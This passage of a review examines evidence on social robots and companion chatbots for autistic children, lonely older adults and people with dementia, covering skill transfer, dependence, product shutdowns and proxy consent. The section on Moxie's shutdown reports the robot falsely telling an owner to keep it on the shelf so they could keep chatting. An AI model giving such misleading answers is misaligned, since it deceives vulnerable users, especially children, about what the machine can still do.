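Another review, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (2026), covers older people without cognitive impairment and compares robots with conversational software without a body. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in four studies of robots (interval 0.02 to 0.94) and by 0.27 in six studies of software (0.17 to 0.37). These figures measure change from before to after, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The difference between them is weak evidence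 that a body helps, because the intervals overlap and the studies did not randomly assign people to robots or software.

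## Whether gains carry over to life without the robot

Some of the improvement in autistic children's social skills may have appeared only while a robot was in the room. Researchers call it transfer when a child also uses a skill with other people in ordinary life, without the robot.

Transfer, which means that a child uses with people what they learned with a robot, is easy to confuse with engagement or comfort. A child may play eagerly with a robot every day, or calm down while playing, without learning anything to use with people. Transfer also differs from maintenance, which means that a gain lasts. A child who follows a parent's gaze the week after therapy but not two months later has shown transfer without maintenance. A child can also maintain a gain without transferring it, for example by still doing well with the robot a year later but not noticing when a classmate points at something.

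Comfort from a robot such as PARO can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last once the robot is gone, but what a robot teaches has to carry over to life without it. To find out whether a lesson worked, researchers have to test the child with a person and without the robot. David and colleagues may not have done this in their first trial.

Researchers can also add a withdrawal phase, in which they take the robot away and keep measuring. Taking it from every family shows whether a gain lasts after the robot is gone. Researchers can instead take it from a randomly chosen half, then compare families with and without the robot over the same weeks.

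### Practising with a predictable partner

The predictability that attracts therapists to robots could also limit what autistic children learn from them. A robot turns its head towards a toy the same way each time and then waits. A classmate may glance at the toy for half a second while talking about something else, and may wander off if the child is slow to respond. A child who has practised only with the robot may have learned to respond to its clear signal, and may not recognise a classmate's quicker, less obvious one.

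Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, suggest a second problem, a "comfort trap". A robot is always available, demands little of the child and rarely does anything surprising. These qualities may reduce anxiety, but they may also give the child less reason to seek out people, who take more effort. Meng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not measure how well the children tolerated uncertainty or how they divided their time.

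There is reason to expect gains to carry over to life without the robot. A therapist can make the exercises less predictable as the child improves, and a less anxious child may be more willing to approach other people.

### Taking a robot away from families who had one

Meng and colleagues studied 40 autistic children in China, aged five to nine, who already had a Qrobot at home and had used it for no more than three months. Qrobot is a consumer product, a talking desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of the Chinese messaging service QQ. It turns its head, tells stories, plays music and runs quizzes, some of them about emotions. The families followed no therapy programme.

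The researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep the robot and 20 to store it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. They collected data at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Guardians rated the child's social motivation (the drive to seek out and enjoy company), empathy and anxiety. The children answered questions about their own anxiety and took the children's version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that describes what the person is feeling or thinking.

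The table gives average scores at the start and after eight weeks. Higher scores are better for the first three outcomes and worse for the two anxiety scales. A negative d means children who kept the robot had lower scores at the end.

| Outcome | Source | Kept the robot | Lost the robot | Cohen's d at eight weeks (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 | −1.75 (−2.51 to −0.99) |
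| Reading emotions | Test of child | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 | −1.08 (−1.77 to −0.39) |
| Empathy | Guardian | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 | −0.90 (−1.57 to −0.22) |
| Anxiety | Guardian | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 | −0.92 (−1.59 to −0.24) |
| Anxiety and depression | Child | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 | −2.30 (−3.13 to −1.47) |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, but they ended up behind the other group on all three social measures. They also liked using it. At the end they gave it an average of 98 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire, so the poor social results can't be blamed on a frustrating machine. (The questionnaire was designed for adults, and researchers read it aloud to children who needed help, so the exact score means little.)

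Interviews with guardians fitted the same pattern. One child could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. Another child, whose family had put the robot away, began bringing picture books to his mother and sometimes tried to join other children at the playground.

### How far to trust the result

The analysis covers 37 children, 19 who kept the robot and 18 who lost it, and all the guardians knew which group their child was in. Social motivation and empathy were measured only by guardians' ratings, and a guardian who has just put the robot away may look for signs that the child is turning to people. The emotion test is less open to this bias because its answers are right or wrong whatever the guardian expects, and its results also favoured the children who lost the robot. But the test had children choose words for photographs,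 which is different from responding to a person, and nobody observed them with other people under controlled conditions.

The groups also differed by chance in how long ago the children had been diagnosed with autism. The average was about 21 months for children who lost the robot and 15 months for the others, so the first group may have had more help by then. Adjusting for time since diagnosis and for age barely changed the results.

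After the robot was removed, guardians in 11 of the 18 withdrawal families described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine described more time with tablets or television. If the extra attention from adults produced the social gains, the robot itself may have done no harm. But the adults may have stepped in because the robot was gone, which would mean it had been taking up time they would otherwise have spent with the child. Separating these explanations would require a third group that kept the robot while the adults added the same shared activities.

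Qrobot keeps no record of use that the researchers could check. Guardians in 16 of the 19 families that kept it said the child used it daily or almost daily, but they could not say exactly how long the child used it or for what. The researchers also could not confirm that the robot stayed in the cupboard in the other homes.

The effects are so large that they are hard to believe. So and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine studies in which therapy aimed directly at joint attention improved it by 0.66 standard deviations. Putting the toy robot away in a cupboard apparently made more than twice that difference to social motivation. The groups' changes in score differed by even more than their final scores did, because the children who lost the robot had started with lower scores. The difference in change was 13.4 points, about two standard deviations.

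It is also odd that the children who kept the robot changed so much, since they already had it and the trial altered nothing in their lives. Their own anxiety scores fell by 24 points in eight weeks. The children who lost the robot did not become more anxious, although one might expect them to if it had been keeping them calm.

The emotion test raises a further doubt because children within each group changed by such similar amounts. The narrow confidence interval for the difference in change (3.1 to 4.7 points) implies a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. The test has 28 questions with four possible answers each, so a child who averages 14 correct answers might know about nine and guess the rest. If children guessed afresh each time, luck alone would give their changes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. They may have repeated many of their earlier guesses, which would reduce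 this variation, but the results are still more uniform than one would expect from young children.

The trial therefore cannot reliably show whether a robot holds children back, or by how much. However, daily use of a robot that the children liked and found easy to use brought no visible social gain over those eight weeks. Anxiety and social behaviour also changed in different directions, so researchers who measure only one cannot assume that the other has improved too.

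The trial also does not show what happens when a family first buys a robot. All the children had already used one, so both groups would have had any early benefit. The children who lost the robot might have been using skills they first practised with it when they interacted with people. A trial of new users, with a group that never receives a robot, could test for these early benefits.

### A month of games with a caregiver

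An earlier American study of a very different robot programme had a more hopeful result. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) installed a prototype of Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12, all with a nonverbal IQ of at least 70. For 30 days the robot ran a half-hour session, without an operator, for the child and a caregiver, usually the mother. It told a story, led games on a touch screen and adjusted their difficulty to the child's results.

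Engagement stayed high. Children played for an average of 27 minutes in the first five sessions and 25 in the last five. They also got better at the games, and every child reached the top level of one of them. None of this shows transfer, so a researcher also tested joint attention during ordinary play, without the robot. The researcher gave six prompts, such as looking at something to see whether the child would follow. Nine children had usable results at all four points:

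| Time of test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.2 |

Scores rose by 5.2 points during the month with the robot (p = 0.001). They had not risen in the month before, so the children's normal development and other therapies are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The improvement was in how the children did with a person, which is evidence of transfer.

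The evidence that the gains lasted is weaker. A month after the robot left, scores were 2.6 points above those on its first day, about half the original gain, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.083). The first-day score was also the lowest of the four, which makes the gains look larger. Compared with the average of the two scores from before the sessions began, the children gained 4.6 points and kept 1.9. With nine children, the researchers could not tell whether the skill faded or the later score was low by chance. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may fade without continued support.

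Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact and communicated more, both with them and with other people. But the caregivers knew about the treatment, and on the first day all 12 gave the same middle rating for the child's eye contact with them, which suggests the scale captured little about how the children differed at the start. The caregivers stopped filling in the survey when the robot left.

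The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Each child also had new games and up to half an hour a day of structured play with a caregiver. A tablet and the same caregiver might have helped as much. Scassellati and colleagues describe their study as an open-label pilot, in which the people involved knew about the treatment, and they call for randomized trials.

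The American and Chinese results conflict less than they seem to, because time with a caregiver could explain part of the improvement in both studies. In the American study, Jibo's daily half-hour sessions brought a caregiver and child together. In the Chinese study, children could use Qrobot at any time without an adult, and many adults began doing more with the child after the family put the robot away. To test this explanation, researchers could give two groups the same games and the same time with a caregiver, but give only one group the robot.

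### Other tests with a human partner

Kumazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of robotic intervention on joint attention in children with autism*, tested whether gains made with a robot carried over to a conversation with a person minutes later. Autistic children aged five and six talked to one adult for about five minutes, then to either a second adult or CommU, a small robot with large moving eyes, and then to the first adult again. In each conversation, the partner looked towards a picture four times, and two raters unaware of the study's purpose counted how often the child looked too.

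Among the 16 children who met the robot, the average score with the first adult rose from 1.00 to 1.69 out of 4. Among the 12 who met only people, it fell from 1.25 to 1.00. The difference between the groups' changes was significant, and no child in the robot group did worse with the adult afterwards. Talking to the robot seems to have helped with the next conversation. But the adult, the room and the task were the same, and everything took place in one visit. The robot may have taught the children something, or it may have kept them interested while the other group grew bored.

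In a Hong Kong trial of plays performed by robots or people, So and colleagues waited longer before their final test. The children were autistic and had intellectual disabilities, with an average IQ of around 40, so many would have struggled to explain what the sessions did for them. An adult tested their joint attention before the sessions, straight afterwards and a month later, using different toys in the later tests than in the first.

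Children who had watched the robots initiated joint attention more often right after the sessions and still did so a month later. Their responses to the adult's gaze and pointing did not improve significantly until the one-month test. The group that had watched people did not improve significantly on either skill, and the two groups' changes over time differed significantly.

This is the strongest sign of both transfer and maintenance in these studies, because the children were tested with a person and the comparison group had the same lessons. But observers judged that the robot sessions followed the planned procedure 97% of the time and the human sessions only 80%, so a better-rehearsed pair of actors might have narrowed the gap between the groups. Each group also had only 19 children, and choosing a toy when an adult asks is quite different from interacting with other children on a playground.

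Other trials found less. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial by Zheng and colleagues in which toddlers practised joint attention with the robot NAO. Nine toddlers had four sessions of about ten minutes each, and 11 stayed on a waiting list. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they responded, either during the robot exercises or outside them. Forty minutes of practice may have been too little, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

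So and colleagues also summarise a trial by Srinivasan and colleagues with 36 school-age children. Joint attention improved among children who had rhythm sessions led by a person and among those who had their usual care, but not among those whose sessions were led mainly by the NAO robot. However, the robot could not perform the same movements as the person, so the two kinds of session also differed in content.

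In another trial they summarise, children aged four to seven had either standard therapy alone or standard therapy plus sessions playing a game with Cozmo, a toy robot. In the game, the children had to say which of two cubes Cozmo was looking at. Those who played with it improved more at making requests and starting social interactions, but not at joint attention, the skill the game exercised. Perhaps the sessions made the children more sociable in general without teaching them to follow a gaze. Some of the differences may also have been due to chance.

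School is a harder test, because teachers see the child among other children and away from the clinic. In the Dutch trial by van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues, parents reported a clear advantage for therapy with a robot, but teachers did not. The researchers suggest that teachers' ratings may have been insensitive to change, or that two sessions with each teacher were too few to change what happened at school.

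### Designs for handing over to people

Several teams have tried to design robot activities that help gains carry over, for example by making another person necessary to the game. In a game that Scassellati and colleagues designed, the child builds a rocket on the screen while the caregiver looks away. The child then has to tell the caregiver how to build the same rocket, and later they swap roles. The robot keeps time and encourages them, while the child practices conversation with the caregiver.

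Jibo also tried to direct the child's attention with its gaze. When the child looked at the robot, it turned towards the screen and then towards the caregiver. In *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention for Children*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025) used software to analyse 156 hours of video from these sessions. They count 13 children, one more than the original paper. Children looked at their caregivers more often in the last week than in the first. After the second week, they also looked at their caregivers more often straight after making eye contact with the robot.

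Less encouragingly, the caregivers looked at the child less often as the month went on, and more often at the robot. Their looks at the screen lasted 166 seconds on average, compared with six seconds for their looks at the child. The robot was present throughout the recordings, so they show whether it prompted the intended behaviour but not whether that behaviour continued without it. Ramnauth and colleagues also found that children's habits diverged after two weeks, and they recommend longer studies so that the novelty can wear off.

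*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* describes a robot that directs some of its help at the parent. The researchers connected MiRo-E, an animal-like robot, to a large language model and placed it between a parent and child who were building a Lego model under a time limit. If the child made progress or got stuck, the robot encouraged the parent to praise the child's efforts and suggested how. If the two became tense, it might suggest that the parent comfort the child with a gentle touch. A researcher watched and decided when the robot should step in. The rest of the time, the language model was switched off, and the robot closed its eyes and lowered its head as if falling asleep. Only two families tried it, so nobody knows whether parents would keep up the habits without the robot.

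In each joint session of the Dutch therapy, after the 15 minutes with NAO, the therapist coached the parent to prompt and reward the child without the robot. There were also four sessions for parents alone, and a therapist visited the school or nursery to involve the teacher. The robot was not used in either.

Meng and colleagues go further and propose planning for the robot's role to shrink over time. Its sessions could get shorter, and it could talk less and leave pauses in which the child has to turn to someone else. Each activity might end with a task for two people, such as asking a parent how they feel. If the child is upset, the robot could start a breathing exercise and then have the parent take over. Caregivers would report each week whether the child had used a skill with a person.

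The researchers could not test these ideas because they could not change Qrobot's software. A suitable trial would give all the families the same robot and randomly assign half of them to a version that gradually withdraws. Assessors who did not know which version a child had would observe the child with other people, and the robot would record its own use. The trial should also measure anxiety, since only the children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, and gradual withdrawal could undo that benefit.

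These designs also require more work from adults. A game that needs a parent every day saves the parent no time, though developers often promote robots as a way to ease the load on therapists and families. Some families may want a robot mainly because the child can use it alone, even if the child then learns less that is useful with people.

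## Attachment, dependence and the loss of the robot

People who can use a robot alone, at any hour, may come to depend on it. They may also lose it suddenly, because some robots stop working when the company behind them closes. Researchers have rarely measured how much users depend on these robots, partly because researchers use "attachment" to mean several different things.

### Attachment, habit, dependence and displacement

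People can love a robot they rarely use, or use one every day without being very upset when it breaks. The table separates these cases.

| | What it is | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A lasting tie to one particular robot, which the person seeks out for comfort | Set a mildly stressful task with the person's own robot, with an identical unfamiliar one, and with none |
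| Habitual use | Regular use as part of a routine | Log when and for how long the person uses the robot |
| Dependence | Reliance that causes distress when the robot is gone or crowds out other people and activities | Interrupt the service briefly and record distress, and ask how much the person needs it |
| Displacement | Less contact with people because of the robot | Randomly assign people to have the robot or not, and count their contacts with others |

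*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) takes its definition of attachment from the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth. In Ainsworth's account, an emotional bond lasts, matters to the person, makes them want to be near a particular partner, and causes distress when the two are separated. It is an attachment only if the person also turns to that partner for comfort when something is wrong and explores more confidently when the partner is available. Enjoying a robot, trusting it or spending hours with it does not meet this definition.

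Researchers can test whether a user is attached to one particular robot by offering an identical machine, even one with the history of past interactions copied onto it. If the user still wants the original, the attachment is to that robot. If a resident with dementia settles equally well with any PARO, the care home can keep a spare, but a spare will not console a child who wants his own robot back.

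Dependence on a robot is hard to observe. Khan and Blagrove warn that when a robot stops responding, distress at losing a companion may look the same as irritation at a broken tool. Questionnaires could help to tell the two apart, but with advanced dementia, observers would have to look for signs such as searching or agitation instead.

Loneliness scores don't measure displacement, because someone may feel less lonely with a robot while seeing fewer people. Displacement can also start with relatives, who may visit less often because they think the robot is company enough.

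### How rarely robot studies measured them

Khan and Blagrove applied their tests to a sample of published studies, which they chose as examples rather than through a systematic search. Seven of these studies used the words "bond" or "bonding" without enough evidence that any lasting relationship existed. In one, 16 people heard a robot give two speeches of less than three minutes each, then rated a single statement about feeling a bond with it.

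Only one line of research, on owners of the robot dog AIBO, clearly showed that people preferred their own robot to an equivalent one. These owners paid a repair firm to keep their own dogs running instead of adopting working replacements. No study showed both this preference and a physical effect, such as lower stress, that depended on the particular robot.

A study by Nozawa and colleagues came closest to testing attachment. Families kept a robot at home for seven days, and children touched it more during a separation episode, as one would expect if it comforted them. But the researchers did not offer the children a second, unfamiliar robot, which might have comforted them just as well.

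Trials of whether robots help people rarely measured dependence or the displacement of human contact. Neither is among the seven outcomes in Kim and Jeon's meta-analysis. The trial of BOCCO emo near Tokyo was unusual in counting participants' contacts with other people, and the number did not measurably change.

### Less company, or more?

Critics of companion robots and chatbots fear a wider version of the "comfort trap" that Meng and colleagues proposed for autistic children. If a machine is always available and seems to care, people may use it more and have less time for each other. Suppliers advertise some of these qualities. *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) quotes marketing for children's robots that promises support "24/7" from a companion that is "always patient, always present".

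Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* reports similar concerns about companion apps. Valentina Pitardi, who studies their emotional effects, points out that the characters in these apps are always available and rarely criticise anyone's opinions. Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specialises in autism, worries that the apps could deepen users' isolation without a trained therapist's guidance.

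The same qualities could also lead to more contact with people. The magazine interviewed Elías López, a 34-year-old autistic data analyst who works night shifts and rarely sees colleagues. He practised conversations on an app called Paradot, including how to tell someone that he is autistic. He said this gave him the confidence to tell people, and that they reacted better than he had feared. He also complained that the app's characters agree with everything. One man's account cannot show how often such practice helps in conversations with people, and López was already trying to improve his dealings with others.

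Evidence on whether robots increase social interaction is mixed. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found three studies in which using PARO in groups increased social interaction or engagement among older people, most of whom had dementia. Similar studies of people using the robot individually did not report this effect. Only one of the three group studies, the Auckland trial by Liang and colleagues, had a control group. The other two, with 12 and 16 participants, compared the same people before and after the robot arrived, so novelty or extra attention from staff could explain the change.

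Evidence that robots displace human contact is just as thin. Residents in the Japanese study by Takayanagi and colleagues talked less to a staff member when they had PARO than when they had a toy lion, but that was a single session. The autistic children in Meng and colleagues' trial did better socially after losing their robot, though the size of that effect is hard to believe.

As with loneliness, the outcome may depend on who else is present. The same robot seal could increase contact with other people when used in a lounge but reduce it when used in a bedroom.

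Families and staff also decide how much company a dependent person gets. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed 20 people who cared for older parents and told them about a widow whose three children used a robot to help look after her. Most participants strongly objected because they feared that a robot would leave their parents lonelier and considered care a family duty. AboJabel and Abo-Rass also suggest that technology may ease relatives' consciences while they visit less. The participants were giving opinions about an imaginary robot, and the study excluded carers of people with dementia.

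### Can a robot help users and staff at once?

Advocates often argue that a robot can improve its user's life while freeing carers for other work. Haltaufderheide and colleagues examined the evidence for this "double-benefit argument" in 39 reports that compared robots and similar devices with other care or with users' earlier condition. They found support for the claim that robots improve users' lives, mainly from studies of PARO, although the benefits depended on the users and the setting. No study showed that carers had fewer tasks, or that they spent any time they saved on other care. The review did not cover whether carers felt relieved.

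The two benefits may also conflict. PARO's social effects appeared in group sessions, which somebody has to run. Haltaufderheide and colleagues suggest that carers' work may change to supervising the robot rather than disappear. Staff save time if they leave a resident alone with the robot, but the resident then has the robot's company instead of a person's.

The argument looks stronger for robots with practical tasks. In one trial in the review, 60 people went home after hospital treatment for chronic lung disease, some of them with a robot called iRobi that helped them follow their treatment. The people with the robot did so more reliably than the control group, and the robot saved more money than it cost. This result has little bearing on whether a robot can replace a carer's company.

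Family carers may benefit too. AboJabel and Abo-Rass describe a Chinese study of 27 people caring for older relatives with cognitive decline. After six weeks, the 19 who had a companion robot reported less strain than the eight without one. The groups were small, so the result is tentative. A full evaluation would also cover what the relatives gained or lost, including how much time the carers spent with them.

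### Shutdowns of Jibo and Moxie

Jibo, the tabletop robot in Scassellati and colleagues' study of autistic children, was also a consumer product. According to The Robot Report, the investment firm SQN Venture Partners bought the assets of Jibo's maker in late 2018. A few months later, some owners found a new menu item named "Goodbye". When they pressed it, the robot announced that its servers would soon go offline and thanked them for having it around.

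Owners had received little other explanation. According to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, SQN had kept the servers running, but updates had stopped and the service had begun to malfunction. Jibo's managers had apparently said nothing to owners for more than six months. Headlines in a forum thread, *Social robot Jibo does one last dance before its servers shut down*, show that the company NTT Disruption was keeping the robot going by July 2020.

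The closure of Embodied, the California company that made Moxie, affected children more directly. Embodied designed the small robot to teach children social and emotional skills, and promoted it for autistic children. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that Moxie cost $799 and was for children aged five to ten. It relied on a large language model running on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out, and that Moxie would probably stop working within days.

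The company's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, had told Scientific American that children could easily think of Moxie as "a real being". Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye to the robot. In another video, an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replied that she should, so that they could keep chatting, a false answer that a child might well have believed.

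Embodied at first offered families little help with the closure. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reports that the company was ending refunds, warranties and repairs, although customers on payment plans still had to pay. Parents received a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. Embodied also looked for another company to take over the service.

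Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot from their own equipment at home. Its *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update first, because the company's servers would close by 30 January 2025. Some families found out too late, including one owner who missed the deadline while moving house and asked in the user forum thread *Moxie Christmas Miracle* whether the robot could still be restored. Yang and colleagues criticise OpenMoxie for its late notice, lack of support and technical difficulty.

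*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's announcements and users' online reactions. It found no structured farewell, so parents had to handle the technical problems, the explanations and their children's feelings. It recommends that companies plan a robot's last interactions as carefully as its first.

Nobody knows how many children were badly upset. Parents were more likely to film a child who was crying than one who was not upset. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults four clips chosen because the children in them were distressed, so their survey measures public opinion of such scenes. Participants blamed the company most often, but many also held parents, developers, marketers or the government responsible. They were almost evenly divided on whether companies should have to keep such a service running. Supporters of such a requirement suggested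 that robots should retain some basic functions without the internet.

Consumer groups had already asked the US Federal Trade Commission for similar protections, including a guaranteed minimum period of support. Popular Science questioned whether this would work for robots that need a remote language model. OpenMoxie suggests that a home version is possible if the supplier prepares one, but a bankrupt company would struggle to start that work. A solvent company can do more, as Amazon did when it withdrew its patrol robot Astro, refunding the full price of about $2,350 and adding a $300 credit.

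### Planned removals and retired robots

Trials that deliberately took robots away had mixed results. Depressive symptoms rose in the PARO group after Liang and colleagues removed the robotic seals from people with dementia, and some Australian residents were angry when an assistant collected theirs. The autistic children in Meng and colleagues' trial did not become more anxious without their robot. In each case, the families or staff knew in advance that the robot would be taken away and could prepare for it.

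Other families could keep their robot. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) revisits 19 Toronto families who had bought Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud, when their children were aged three to six. Four years later, the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had the robot, and the other had given theirs to a cousin's child.

Use of the robot, Luka, fell sharply after the first year and stayed low, yet 12 families described an emotional attachment to it. Eight children called it a friend or part of the family. Someone who looked only at the usage records could have concluded that the robot no longer mattered to them. The families had bought Luka themselves and taken part in a six-month study, so they were probably keener on it than most.

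The robot's service stopped briefly once in this study, when a family let the battery run down. Their nine-year-old son cried that they had killed the robot, and he calmed down once it restarted. After that, the family kept it charged. Khan and Blagrove nonetheless cite the study as one in which nothing interrupted the robot's service, so that nobody could observe distress at its loss.

Most of the children seem to have lost interest in Luka gradually, while it still worked, whereas Moxie's users could not choose when to stop. This contrast suggests that how a relationship with a robot ends matters, as well as how strong the attachment is, but no study has compared a gradual ending with a sudden one.

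### A four-week chatbot trial

The most detailed evidence on reliance comes from a chatbot rather than a robot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an interaction mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

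The trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The dependence questionnaire covered distress when apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Scores were low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness). The analysis adjusted for each person's starting scores, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because their social life got worse during the month.

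Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all participants. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain either change. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to choose some people at random and either limit their use or give them no chatbot.

The random assignment does show that design affects use. People with the text version averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. Speech may take longer than text, but the result fits the first step in the critics' argument, that a more human manner leads to more use.

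The study fits the rest of the argument less well. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice version of the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although these advantages shrank or disappeared with longer daily use. This comparison no longer relies purely on random assignment, because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent. A warm or intimate chatbot did not consistently produce more dependence than a plain one.

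Fang and colleagues found that people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial. They measured how people saw the chatbot only at the end, so the dependence could have come first.

These participants were very different from those in most robot trials. They averaged 40 years old (standard deviation about 12), and nearly half worked full time. Older participants tended to become more dependent, but hardly any can have been as old as a typical care home resident. The researchers also did not set out to study people with cognitive impairments, so the trial provides little evidence about people with dementia.

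Data on children are also scarce, according to *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), although AI toys and chatbots are already common in children's bedrooms and classrooms.

### When companion apps change or close

A chatbot can change or disappear overnight too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyses posts from five Reddit forums about companion apps. Users' reactions to the loss depended on whether they thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it, whom they held responsible, and whether they believed the change was permanent. The study reports that no major platform had deliberately designed a way to end these relationships.

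Khan and Blagrove cite research by De Freitas and colleagues that recorded users' distress after companion apps shut down and after updates changed a companion's personality. To a user, such an update may remove the companion even though its name and face remain.

Measures to protect users can also cause distress. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes how Character.AI restricted users under 18 after a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old. The company capped their use at two hours a day and moved to end open-ended chats. Young users filled forums with panicked and grieving posts, and some said they were losing the only "person" who listened to them. Their reaction may show that the restrictions were necessary, that the company introduced them too abruptly, or both.

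Forum posts cannot show how common such reactions are, because people who are not much affected have little reason to post. They also leave out most people with advanced dementia, who are unlikely to post and may be unable to explain why they are upset. If their companion changed, a carer might notice only that they had become agitated.

### When reliance does no harm

People rely on glasses, hearing aids and wheelchairs and would be distressed to lose them, but they do not consider these aids harmful. Similarly, grief over a robot shows that it mattered to its owner, but is not evidence that it did harm while it worked. Hours of use are also a poor guide to harm. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people deeply involved in online games fared better than lonely people who played casually.

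Relying on a robot is comparable to relying on a hearing aid if the robot gives a real benefit, leaves contact with other people intact, and will remain available or is easy to replace. A robotic seal that calms someone with dementia can meet these conditions. The person does not need to learn to manage without it, and the care home can keep a second one. But staff must make sure that visits and conversation continue, because the resident may be unable to tell anyone if these stop.

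The case is weaker when the robot is supposed to prepare someone for life without it. If an autistic child practises conversation with a robot in order to talk to other children, continued reliance on the robot may mean the practice has not worked. An autistic adult who prefers talking to a chatbot has a different aim, so others should not judge the result by the child's aim.

Most lonely older adults can decide for themselves how much company they want from a machine, even if they see fewer people as a result. To make that decision, they need to know that the service may change or end. A hearing aid keeps working if its manufacturer goes bankrupt, but Moxie's conversations depended on servers that Embodied could no longer afford.

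## Consent by proxy and the user's understanding of the machine

A person can decide whether a robot's company is worth the risk of losing it only if they understand what the robot is and what may happen to it. Some people with dementia cannot understand this, and young children, autistic or not, cannot legally make the decision. In both cases, researchers ask a relative or guardian for permission, which is called proxy consent. They also look for the person's own agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent), in words or behaviour.

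### What it takes to make a decision

Capacity is the legal and medical term for the ability to make one's own decisions. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people aged 16 and over who lack it. Under the Act, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it to reach a decision, and communicate the decision by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these things because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that decision.

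Suppose a researcher asks a woman with dementia whether she will hold a robotic seal three times a week while an assistant films her. She has to understand that the seal is a machine, that she will be filmed and that she can refuse. She has to weigh the pleasure of the seal against any dislike of being filmed, and then say or signal what she wants. She does not have to remember the conversation that evening, because under the Act a person who retains information only briefly may still be able to decide. The researcher has to explain the study in a way that suits her, for instance with simple words or pictures.

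The same woman might be able to choose whether to hold the seal but not whether a company may store recordings of her voice. Capacity can also fluctuate. Someone too confused by an infection to decide on Monday may recover by Friday. England's Health Research Authority therefore tells researchers, in its *Mental Capacity Act* guidance, to assess capacity for the particular decision at the time it arises.

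The law presumes that adults have the capacity to consent until someone establishes otherwise. A diagnosis of dementia or autism is not enough to prove that they lack it, and neither is an unwise choice. A lonely widower with a good memory can spend his evenings talking to a robot even if his children think it foolish.

### Who decides when the person cannot

If an adult can consent to a study, the researcher needs that adult's consent and nobody else's. If the adult lacks the capacity to consent, English law, through the Mental Capacity Act 2005, imposes safeguards on any study that would require consent from someone with capacity, including one that only observes people or asks them questions. Trials of medicines have separate rules, but the Act would normally cover a trial of a robot in a care home.

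A recognised ethics committee must approve the study, and the HRA does not accept a university committee for this purpose. The research must concern the condition that impairs the person, or its treatment. There must also be good reason to think that a study limited to people who can consent would be less effective. The study must either offer the person a possible benefit that justifies the burden, or seek knowledge about their condition at negligible risk and without seriously restricting their freedom or privacy. A trial of a robot for lonely people in general might not meet the requirement to concern an impairing condition, since loneliness is not an impairment of the mind, but a trial for lonely people with dementia could.

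The researcher then looks for a consultee, usually an unpaid carer or someone else interested in the person's welfare. If nobody suitable is willing, the researcher nominates someone with no connection to the project. The consultee advises on whether the person should take part and what the person would have wanted. In English law this is advice, not proxy consent, so the researcher remains responsible for enrolling the person. But if the consultee believes the person would have declined, the researcher must leave them out.

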